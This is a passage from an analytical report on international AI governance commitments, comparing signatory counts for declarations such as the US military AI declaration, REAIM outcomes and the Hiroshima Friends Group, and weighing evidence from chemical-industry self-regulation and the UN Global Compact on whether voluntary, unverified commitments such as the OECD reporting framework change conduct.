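The United States launched its declaration on military AI in February 2023, but no other country publicly signed the first draft, according to Depp's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). American officials then negotiated a new version with other governments and relaunched it on 1 November with 32 states, including the United States. Wang (2023) reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined by mid-November and that China had not. The total was 54 by March 2024, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

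The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) contains ten measures that states should apply to their own armed forces. For example, senior officials should oversee systems whose failure would have grave consequences, and the forces should test systems throughout their lives and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. The language is much firmer than the New Delhi declaration's, because the endorsing states say they "will" implement these measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done.

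However, the states would mostly be checking themselves. In a commentary with the same title as the declaration, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that the auditing measure gives access only to a state's own defence personnel. Steene, an official at the US Department of Defense, helped to develop the declaration, so this is probably a reliable account of what its drafters intended. The drafters set no deadline or format for the information that states are supposed to release, and no rules for joining or leaving.

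Between the two versions, the negotiators removed a clause saying that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Depp, many of the governments that later signed did not want to appear to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. Their objection was one of principle, since most of them have no nuclear weapons and the clause would not have restricted them.

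The United States gained 53 co-signers after dropping its hardest demand, but that concession may not by itself explain the increase, because the negotiators made other parts of the text stricter at the same time. In the draft, the methods and data behind a military system only had to be auditable, while in the final version they also had to be transparent to defence staff. The United States was also running a diplomatic campaign throughout, which Depp credits with much of the growth after the relaunch.

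A nuclear clause can keep an important country from endorsing a declaration on military AI without keeping out most others. The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. More than 60 countries endorsed the outcome of the second summit, in 2024, which included language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) gives that language as the main reason China did not endorse it.

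Support fell at the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the outcome at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 later that month, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told reporters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Her account fits the idea that heavier demands discourage countries from signing. But the United States had also stopped promoting the summits, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (2026) argues that governments unsure of their relations with Washington find it hard to sign statements that a great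 power might oppose. Because the policies and the US position changed at the same time, the fall cannot be attributed to the wording alone.

In March 2024, the State Department hosted the first meeting of states endorsing the US-led declaration, with 161 participants from 60 countries. The states planned three working groups, but Just Security reports that this process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, leaving the declaration without an organiser.

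### The lists compared

The table compares these texts with the Hiroshima Friends Group. The totals include the EU and other international bodies that signed. No signatory appears to have formally withdrawn from any of the seven.

| Text or group | Who can sign | What they accept | First count | Later count | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments | Best efforts on five principles and five policies | 42 (May 2019) | 47 (May 2024) | Periodic OECD reports |
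| Bletchley Declaration | Governments invited to the summit | Cooperation on understanding AI risks | 29 (November 2023) | – | Later summits and a scientific report |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | AI companies | A published safety framework with thresholds | 16 (May 2024) | 20 (early 2025) | The frameworks themselves |
| Paris statement | Governments and international bodies | Shared priorities | About 60 (February 2025) | – | The next summit |
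| New Delhi Declaration | Governments and international bodies | Recognition of voluntary projects | 88 (21 February 2026) | 91 (24 February 2026) | Voluntary platforms |
| Military AI declaration | Governments | Ten measures for their own forces | 32 (1 November 2023) | 54 (March 2024) | Meeting and working groups, stopped in 2025 |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | Governments | Support for the spirit of the process | 49 (May 2024) | 70 (August 2026) | Meetings and voluntary projects |

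At first sight, the least demanding texts have the most signatories. The New Delhi text has the most signatories and the weakest wording, while the Seoul commitments have the fewest signatories and the most specific promises. The Friends Group, which has one vague condition for joining, has more members than the OECD has adherents.

Part of this pattern comes from differences in who could sign. Nearly 200 governments could in principle have endorsed the New Delhi text, whereas a few dozen companies at most train the kind of model that the Seoul commitments cover. The 20 companies that signed in Seoul may well be a larger share of those eligible than the 91 governments and organisations that endorsed the New Delhi text. Bletchley has few signatories partly because few were invited to the summit.

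A declaration's apparent support also depends on how its sponsor counts supporters. In March 2024, 123 countries co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and 145 co-sponsored another in July on helping countries build AI skills, according to Japan's foreign ministry. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, so a sponsor could count either the co-sponsors or the UN's entire membership as supporters.

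Undemanding wording probably helps governments' texts attract signatures, but it isn't enough by itself. The Paris statement was undemanding, yet two of the most important countries in AI didn't sign it. The military declaration has firmer language than the New Delhi text, and more than 50 states still endorsed it.

Seven cases cannot establish how strong the effect is, because the sponsors, years and subjects all differ, and how much a text demands is partly a matter of judgement. Drafters also write with likely signatories in mind, so they can weaken a text in advance because they expect a government to refuse it. The comparison also leaves out texts that sponsors abandoned because nobody would accept them. A better test would offer the same governments two versions that differ in a single clause. The two versions of the military declaration come closest to that, but the United States changed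 several clauses and campaigned for the second version.

The lack of withdrawals is even weaker evidence of continued support. A government that lost interest could do nothing and avoid having to explain a formal withdrawal in public. The United States has done roughly that with its own military declaration.

### The Manchester Compact proposal

Britain may now be trying to start another list of signatories. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave some details of it.

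*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. The government-run AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

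If it survives the negotiations, the guardrail on independent checks would go well beyond anything in the New Delhi text. Compliance would also be easier to verify than for most of the Hiroshima Code, since an outsider could ask which experts had examined which developer. But Britain has not yet published a draft, so it is too early to say whether governments would promise to require such checks or only recognise that they are important.

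Britain has also not said who would sign. If the Compact became part of a G20 leaders' declaration, every member would have to agree to it, so any of them could block wording it disliked. The Compact would then have broad support from the start, including from China and the United States, as the G20's AI principles did in 2019. If Britain instead opened a separate list, it could start with willing governments and keep stronger wording, but the countries with the most advanced developers might not sign. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and has offered them independent evaluations by the Institute. That could lead to company commitments like those made in Seoul, though he has not announced any.

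Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China on board. Both signed the New Delhi text, but it required almost nothing of them. Just Security reports that in October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, saying it risked leading to a "global governance regime". That vote was about military AI and took place more than a year before Burnham's announcement, so it is only a rough guide to how Washington would respond now.

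The British government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Long negotiations over the Compact could therefore also delay binding rules for British developers.

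## Why governments and companies join, and what membership can show

Governments and companies join AI declarations for many reasons, some of which have little to do with AI. Researchers have studied similar decisions in other fields for decades, including decisions about women's suffrage and pollution from chemical plants. Their explanations differ on who is likely to join and when, so the order in which members joined gives some clues about their motives. It is much weaker evidence of whether joining changed anyone's behavior.

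### Norm cascades

In political science, a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a particular kind of actor, such as a state. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) argue that successful norms go through three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. Once enough have, the norm "cascades" and many more adopt it quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers or earn esteem. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

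Women's suffrage is one of their main examples. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 countries followed in the next twenty years, some without such pressure. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. Sixty governments supported it by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by the end of the year. In both cases, the turning point came when about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm.

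If AI declarations spread in this way, the first members should be governments with committed campaigners at home, and later ones should join in quick succession with little domestic debate. Governments that are unsure of their international standing should be especially keen to join. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist Amy Gurowitz, who argued that Japan accepted international norms on refugees more readily than Germany because Japan felt insecure about its role as a political leader. A similar motive might help explain why Japan has worked so hard on the Hiroshima process, but that is speculation.

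The Friends Group passed a third of UN membership by March 2026, but that doesn't mean a cascade has begun. Finnemore and Sikkink present the one-third figure as a tentative pattern and say scholars had no theory of why norms tip. They also stress that some states matter more than others. Britain and France produced land mines, so their support for the ban counted for more than support from a country that neither made nor used them. For a code on advanced AI, the equivalent states are those with leading developers, and China was not on the October 2025 list of Friends Group members.

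The suffrage figures count countries that changed their laws, whereas the Friends Group figures count governments that expressed support for a process. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish between the existence of a norm and a change in behaviour. They look for evidence of a norm in how governments justify themselves. For example, the United States felt it had to explain why it still needed land mines in Korea, which suggests that it recognised a norm against them. A comparable sign for the Hiroshima process would be a developer feeling obliged to explain why it had released a major model without a transparency report.

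### How governments influence one another

Diffusion happens when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's decision, according to Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006) to a set of articles on the spread of markets and democracy. To show diffusion, a researcher has to rule out that governments acted independently. This is difficult with AI, because almost every government had to respond to ChatGPT at about the same time. Many would have looked for an AI policy even if they had paid no attention to one another.

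Simmons and colleagues describe four ways policies can spread. One is learning, in which governments copy a policy after seeing it work elsewhere. If learning drives membership, new members should join after good results become visible, and most should come from countries that exchange information with existing members. Learning about developers' conduct cannot explain the founding of the Friends Group in May 2024, because less than two months earlier G7 ministers had treated the Code's effect as unknown. Later members could have learned that the meetings were useful, but that is different from learning how the Code affected developers.

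A government may also join because its economic rivals have. One of the articles that Simmons and colleagues introduce finds that developing countries were much more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so. But this kind of competition depends on investors or buyers noticing a policy's effects fairly soon. Investment treaties give foreign investors legal protection, including a way to bring claims, while Friends Group membership gives them nothing comparable. Competition is therefore a weak explanation for the group's growth, though it might matter more to a company whose customers ask about AI safety.

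Coercion occurs when a powerful country uses threats or rewards to get others to adopt a policy. Coercion can also be subtler, as when a large country adopts a standard that smaller ones have little choice but to follow. To establish coercion, researchers need to show that the powerful country wanted the policy and that the countries adopting it depended on that country. Japan clearly wanted more members, and its aid agency trains officials in some of the countries that joined, but no public evidence suggests that Japan made its help conditional on joining.

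Emulation means copying countries that a government regards as peers or leaders, or following expert opinion, without good evidence that the policy works. If emulation drives joining, members should cluster by region, culture or shared organisations. The Friends Group fits this pattern, as its founders were mostly from the OECD and the EU and its later growth was in Southeast Asia. But Japan was also recruiting in Southeast Asia, where countries compete for investment, so recruitment or competition could also explain the pattern. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare each country's joining date with those of its neighbours, trade rivals and fellow members of other organisations, and with its ties to Japan. The study of investment treaties made this kind of comparison and found no effect of region, common language or colonial history.

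### The case for soft law

Governments may also prefer soft law for practical reasons. Guzman and Meyer (2010) note in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not reached a consensus on the subject, but the usual argument is that governments can agree on a non-binding text more quickly than on a treaty and give up less control over their own policy. Governments with different interests can also compromise more easily, and they can change the text as they learn more, which is useful when nobody knows what AI will be able to do in three years.

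Drafters can soften an agreement by making it less binding, making it less precise, or giving outsiders less power to interpret and enforce it. The New Delhi Declaration is soft in all three ways, whereas the Hiroshima Code is at least precise in places.

If this account is right, soft law should attract governments that are not ready to accept a treaty, mainly while uncertainty is still high. Some of them should accept firmer rules as they learn more. Weak wording alone is therefore poor evidence of insincerity. A government that keeps to weak wording for years, even as the risks become clearer, is harder to defend on these grounds.

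### Joining without changing anything

Symbolic adoption means publicly accepting a norm without changing one's behaviour. Simmons and colleagues describe research by David Strang and Patricia Chang on welfare treaties of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues do not assume that the other countries acted in bad faith, since a poor country may sincerely support a standard it can't afford to meet.

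Companies may also join to protect a reputation they share with the rest of their industry. Jennifer Nash studied environmental codes run by American trade associations and found them in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. If one firm has a serious accident, people may blame the whole industry. A large firm may therefore find it worth paying for a code even if smaller firms benefit without doing much.

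King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that firms with a poor record may join such a code to hide that record, which economists call adverse selection. Firms may also join and then not make the promised effort, which is moral hazard. In both cases the code works as a "smoke screen", because outsiders can no longer tell good firms from bad ones by how each responds to criticism.

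Conversely, firms that already do everything in a code may be the first to sign, because they would not have to change anything. A membership list could therefore contain mostly the best firms in an industry or mostly the worst, and joining would not have changed any firm's conduct in either case.

| Explanation | Who should join | When |
|---|---|---|
| Norm cascade | Governments with committed campaigners at home, then governments concerned about their standing | Slowly at first, then quickly after roughly a third have joined |
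| Learning | Governments in contact with successful members | After good results become visible |
| Competition | Rivals of existing members for trade or investment | Soon after a rival joins |
| Coercion | Governments that depend on a powerful supporter of the text | When that supporter applies pressure or offers a reward |
| Emulation | Governments that resemble or admire existing members | After a peer or leader joins, whatever the results |
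| Soft law as a first step | Governments not ready for a treaty | While much is still uncertain |
| Symbolic adoption | Governments that lack the means to comply, and firms with something to hide | When outside pressure is high |

### Why cheap commitments attract members

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law and politics found that states generally comply with their treaties, even when nobody enforces them. They concluded that most violations come from unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity or events outside a government's control. They recommended technical help, better ways of settling disputes and more transparency, rather than punishment. The Friends Group's Action Plan, with its workshops and training, reflects much the same approach.

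Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the finding but not the conclusion. They compare the reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise achieve excellent compliance by signing only agreements that are easy to keep.

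The argument has six steps:

1. States choose which agreements to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break.
2. The depth of an agreement is the change it requires, compared with what states would have done without it.
3. On many issues, each state does best if it cheats while the others cooperate. The deeper the agreement, the faster the temptation to cheat grows compared with the benefits of cooperating.
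4. A deeper agreement therefore needs a more severe punishment to keep members from cheating.
5. States are often unable or unwilling to pay the cost of punishing one another.
6. So they mostly make shallow agreements, and they comply because compliance requires little of them.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the third and fourth steps with a model of two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs if they did not cooperate. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each country expects the other to abandon it for two periods after any cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the cheat gains at once while the punishment comes later and counts for slightly less. Even if both countries threatened to abandon the treaty permanently, they could sustain a cut of at most about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the link between depth and punishment does not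 depend on those particular numbers.

This argument is about compliance. To explain wide membership as well, it needs the premise that joining brings some benefit, such as goodwill from the sponsor or a place at meetings, however little the text requires. A government will then join if that benefit outweighs the burden of changing its conduct. As the burden falls, joining becomes worthwhile for more governments. A text that required no change could attract very many members, all of whom would comply.

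Several treaties fit the argument. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, which is often held up as a success. In the 1970s, the first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set real limits on warships, and members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

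The treaties signed around the end of the Cold War are harder to explain this way. One of them cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40% without formal provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what it would have built without the treaty. They may be right, but their reply depends on an estimate that nobody can check. If researchers can always revise their estimate of what a state would have done anyway, they can make almost any agreement look shallow.

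The argument also applies mainly where members gain by cheating. Parts of the Hiroshima Code give them little reason to cheat. If all developers report incidents in the same format, for example, each benefits from using it. But a developer that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Full compliance with commitments like the shared format would therefore be weak evidence about whether developers would also delay a release.

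### Whether shallow agreements can deepen

Supporters of soft law reasonably reply that a declaration shouldn't be judged by its first text, because an undemanding text can bring governments together, and they may accept more once they know and trust one another. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a version of this argument in Europe, where scholars expected officials who worked together on technical problems to come to trust one another and eventually share an outlook.

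Trade provides the best example of an agreement that deepened. Governments lowered barriers over several decades under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), then went further in the 1990s and founded the World Trade Organization (WTO). However, Downs and colleagues point out that enforcement became stronger at the same time. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Under the WTO, a ruling took effect unless every member agreed to reject it. European governments likewise gave the European Court of Justice more power as they took on deeper obligations to integrate.

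These cases show that deepening is possible, but they give no reason to expect it without enforcement. The stalled US-led military declaration shows that it is not automatic.

The addition of the Reporting Framework deepened the Hiroshima process in one respect. A further step would be a requirement that some members do not yet meet, or an outside check on companies. The G7 could write such a requirement without the Friends Group's consent, so a large membership need not slow it down. But Friends Group members joined on the understanding that they were only supporting the spirit of the process, and some might leave if that changed.

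### Selection and influence

If members of a declaration behave better than non-members, the reason may be that they already differed before joining (selection) rather than that the declaration influenced them. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how easily people can confuse the two.

Suppose 25 of 100 AI firms sign a declaration in favour of publishing safety tests. Just before the signing and again a year later, a researcher counts how many signatories and how many non-signatories publish their tests.

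| | Firms | Publish before | Publish a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 25 | 18 (72%) | 20 (80%) | +8 points |
| Non-signers | 75 | 2 (2.7%) | 8 (10.7%) | +8 points |

After the declaration was signed, the share of firms publishing their tests rose by 8 percentage points in both groups, to 80% of signers and about 11% of other firms. The gap was 69 points both before and after signing, so the comparison shows no effect of signing. Someone who saw only the later figures might wrongly credit the declaration for the gap.

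Comparing only the signers before and after the declaration would also mislead, because two more firms published their tests and a reader might credit the declaration with both. The change among non-signers gives an estimate of what would have happened anyway, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for test results or because a competitor's accident had frightened the whole industry. Subtracting that change from the signers' change, a method called difference-in-differences, gives an estimated effect of zero.

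The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the declaration, the share of signers that publish their tests would have risen by the same number of percentage points as the share of non-signers that do. Researchers can't confirm this directly because they can't observe what the signers would have done if they hadn't signed. They can check whether the two shares rose at the same rate in earlier years. If so, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven.

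There are reasons to doubt it in this example. Only seven signers were not already publishing, so the group had little room to improve. Two of those seven (29%) started within the year, compared with six of the 73 non-signers that had not been publishing (8%). By this measure, the signers look more responsive. That isn't evidence of influence, since firms that choose to sign may already have been closer to publishing, but it shows that the answer can depend on how a researcher measures change.

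The comparison could also miss a real effect of the declaration. Some non-signers may have started to publish because the declaration had made it normal, in which case it caused part of their 8-point rise too. Some of the 18 early publishers may have begun a few months before the signing to be ready for it. With only 25 signers, chance also matters. If one more of them had published, the signers' rise would have been 12 points instead of 8.

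Researchers can better judge whether signing changes what firms do if they match signers with non-signers that had similar practices beforehand, follow both for several years and ask the firms why they changed. It is also hard to tell whether joining changes what governments do, because a country that already has an AI strategy and a ministry to run it is more likely to join the Friends Group and would probably have adopted more AI policies anyway.

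### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Chemical companies tried something similar to the Hiroshima Code more than thirty years earlier. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The worst event was the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care to improve its members' environmental and safety record and, with it, the industry's reputation.

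Its roughly 180 members had to adopt the programme as a condition of membership. King and Lenox describe ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered how to run an environmental programme but not what it had to achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The programme did not require an outsider to check them.

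The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any for doing so. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox note that this was partly because of antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. The association relied instead on embarrassment among chief executives, new values within the industry and thousands of meetings a year at which members could share good practice. Many economists expected such a programme to fail without penalties, while other scholars thought informal pressure could be enough.

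King and Lenox tested these two views by comparing participants with other chemical firms, looking at which firms joined and how the programme affected their behaviour. Their findings, published in 2000, supported the economists' view. Firms' incentive to take the benefits without making the effort could outweigh even strong informal pressure, and they concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

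The comparison with other firms was essential. Lenox said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the whole chemical industry had become cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The association could therefore have pointed to real improvements among its members, just as the declaration's sponsors in the example could point to two more firms publishing their tests.

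In the same article, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise. The reform partly supports the idea that a shallow programme can become stricter, but it came after outsiders had shown that the original version was not working. Stricter rules do not necessarily reduce pollution, so the reform alone does not show that members' conduct improved.

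### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, which began in 2000, asks companies to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Its designers relied mainly on shared norms and learning to keep members to their promises. In 2011 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit criticised the Compact for not monitoring members' commitments enough, according to Common Dreams (2011). The inspectors credited it with getting the UN and business to work together, but thought it had been less successful at getting companies to act on their promises.

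Research on American firms supports the same conclusion. Political scientists followed about 3,000 of them from 2000 to 2010, using several methods to account for firms choosing whether to join. Compact members did worse than non-members on the more costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only in more superficial ways. This result would be expected if adoption were symbolic, but the study covers only American firms, and it is difficult to remove selection effects completely when membership isn't randomly assigned.

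More encouragingly, research using public records of human-rights allegations finds that Compact members are significantly more likely to respond and take some responsibility when campaigners accuse them of abuse. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because answering an accusation is much easier than reorganising a supply chain, and a company that has publicly endorsed human rights may find silence embarrassing. A response is still a change in conduct, and critics can follow up on it.

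For AI declarations, this suggests that researchers should look separately at actions that demand little of members and those that demand a lot. Membership might well make a developer more willing to answer questions about an incident but no more willing to delay a release. A score that combined the two kinds of action could hide both results.

### What monitoring and sanctions add

To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment, a facility must pass an independent audit, and it needs further audits to keep the certificate. In the mid-2000s, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied facilities in the United States and found that certified ones complied better with clean-air law and polluted less, after allowing for differences between facilities that sought certification and those that did not.

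Like the original Responsible Care codes, ISO 14001 covers management and sets no limit on pollution. A standard can therefore improve conduct without specifying results, and outside audits are a plausible reason why this one did. But the facilities were also subject to clean-air law, so government inspectors could catch some of the failures that auditors missed. It is unclear whether the standard would work as well in an industry with few legal requirements, which is closer to the position of many AI developers.

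The American nuclear industry went further. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, assesses power plants itself. King and Lenox report that it had twice shown its assessments to the government regulator, which could then carry out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute did not need its own power to close plants because it could turn to the regulator.

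King says that effective programmes tend to discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that some discipline is necessary because the whole industry often suffers when one firm behaves badly, so each firm has too little reason to behave well.

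Outside scrutiny can also discourage exaggeration. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) studied greenwashing, in which companies give a misleadingly good account of their environmental record. Companies with poor records were especially unlikely to greenwash in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties, where they ran a greater risk of exposure.

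These programmes differ in more than their monitoring, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of an audit or a penalty. For example, ISO 14001 certifies individual facilities, while the Global Compact admits whole companies. Still, the programmes without outside checks had weaker results on costly conduct, and a regulator with legal powers backed up the nuclear industry's own assessments.

By these standards, the Hiroshima process, with its self-reporting and lack of penalties, is closest to the early version of Responsible Care. But chemical companies sent their self-assessments to their trade association, whereas the OECD publishes the reports it receives, so campaigners, customers and competitors can compare a developer's account with its conduct if the account is specific enough to check.

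## How companies report under the Hiroshima code

Organisations report under the Hiroshima process by completing the OECD's Reporting Framework. The OECD opened version 1 on 7 February 2025 and launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026.

### Pledges and eligibility

Organisations can pledge in advance to report, but they don't have to. At the launch, the OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had pledged, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked for the first reports by 15 April 2025 and has accepted others at any time since. Seven of the 19 organisations in the first batch had not pledged, including Fayston Preparatory School and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs.

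The OECD accepted version 1 reports only from organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or GPAI or adhere to the Recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues write that the framework is open to anyone who develops or deploys advanced AI systems, so an organisation does not have to train models itself. The OECD defines these systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, which would include a spam filter.

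### The questionnaire

Version 1 had 39 questions in seven sections, with between two and eight questions in each.

| Section | What organisations describe |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How they find and assess risks, through testing, incident reports and work with outsiders |
| Risk management and information security | What they do about security flaws, privacy incidents and similar problems |
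| Transparency reporting | What they publish on their systems' capabilities, uses and limitations |
| Governance and incident management | Their internal policies, and what they tell the public about managing risk |
| Content authentication and provenance | How they let users know that AI is involved |
| Research and investment | Their work on AI safety and on reducing harm to society |
| Human and global interests | How they spread the benefits of AI and help users understand it |

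The OECD set no page limit, and each organisation decided whether to report on a particular model or the whole company. According to a table by Bogen and colleagues, the shortest 2025 report was nine pages, from a small German consultancy, and the longest was 60 pages, from Microsoft. Anthropic's report was ten pages.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. That is plausible only for an organisation that already has written policies and test results. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* explains that companies can reuse much of the evidence they have prepared for European regulators. Reporting therefore takes the least effort for organisations that already do much of what the Code recommends, which is a reason to expect them to be overrepresented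 among those that report.

The OECD also tells organisations to leave out confidential information. A developer can describe its security testing without revealing which attacks succeeded.

### What the OECD checks

The organisation must attest that its answers are accurate "to the best of their knowledge at the time of submission". Under the version 1 rules, OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. They may ask privately for further information, or for an extra submission between annual reports.

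If a developer wrote that outside experts test every model before release, and linked to a policy containing that promise, the OECD would check that the link worked but not who the experts were or whether they had tested the latest model.

Even the completeness check is easy to pass. TELUS Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, according to Bogen and colleagues, but the OECD still published its report.

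The OECD now states in a disclaimer above the reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" their content before publication. Each organisation is responsible for what it discloses, including anything it reveals by accident. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under its name, sometimes in batches. Reports submitted between June and September 2026 all have a publication date of 2 October.

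### Listing and delisting

An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire can appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public list of names, logos and reports. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes the brand's emblem as a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots in the form of a neural network.

The OECD states that it neither endorses the practices of the organisations it lists nor confirms that they comply with the Code. A customer who sees the emblem on a supplier's website can conclude that the supplier answered the questions, but not how well.

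Under the rules, an organisation must file again at least every 12 months, although in its announcements the OECD only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. It may delist an organisation for any of four reasons:

- The organisation was not based in an eligible country.
- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It did not respond in time to a request for an extra submission.
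- It acted in a way that was inconsistent with its report, or knowingly gave inaccurate information.

Only the fourth concerns what an organisation does with AI, and the test is whether its conduct matches its own report. A developer that truthfully reported doing no outside testing would pass. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, so a journalist, customer or former employee would probably have to discover any mismatch, and the rules contain no procedure for complaints.

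The OECD does not appear to have announced any delisting. On 30 November 2026 its online catalogue still contained all 25 reports from 2025, although nine of the organisations had published nothing further for over a year. They were Abeja, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education business. (TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, did report again.) This does not prove that all nine are still on the brand list, because the OECD could remove an organisation from the list and leave its old report in the catalogue.

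Strict enforcement of the 12-month limit would have removed the first 19 organisations from the list. All of them had filed by 23 April 2025, and by the catalogue's dates none filed again until June 2026 at the earliest. They had a reasonable excuse, since the OECD was rewriting the questionnaire at the time. In March 2026 it announced on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page that the new version would be available shortly. But five of the 19 had still not filed again six months after version 2.0 opened, and there is no sign that they lost anything as a result.

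### The 2024 pilot

The OECD tested a draft of the questionnaire in the summer of 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*, participants praised the Code's coverage of important risks but found some questions repetitive, some instructions unclear and some key terms undefined. They also wanted a closer fit with other voluntary reporting schemes and worried about what would happen to sensitive information.

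Italy, which held the G7 presidency, set out the next steps in the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD would compare the draft with other reporting frameworks, shorten the text where it could, build an online form and propose the brand. These changes dealt mainly with duplication and convenience, and the plan included no outside check on the answers.

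Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that advised on the framework had filed a report. The pilot had participants from the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but by the end of November 2026 the catalogue had no report from any of those countries, though Google's report presumably covers its London-based laboratory, Google DeepMind.

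### What version 2.0 changed

Some respondents to version 1 were unsure whether to answer as developers or as deployers. Small firms often lacked the staff to work this out, and some specialised companies assumed the framework was meant for makers of large models. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues recommended matching the questions to an organisation's role and size, and combining structured questions with open ones.

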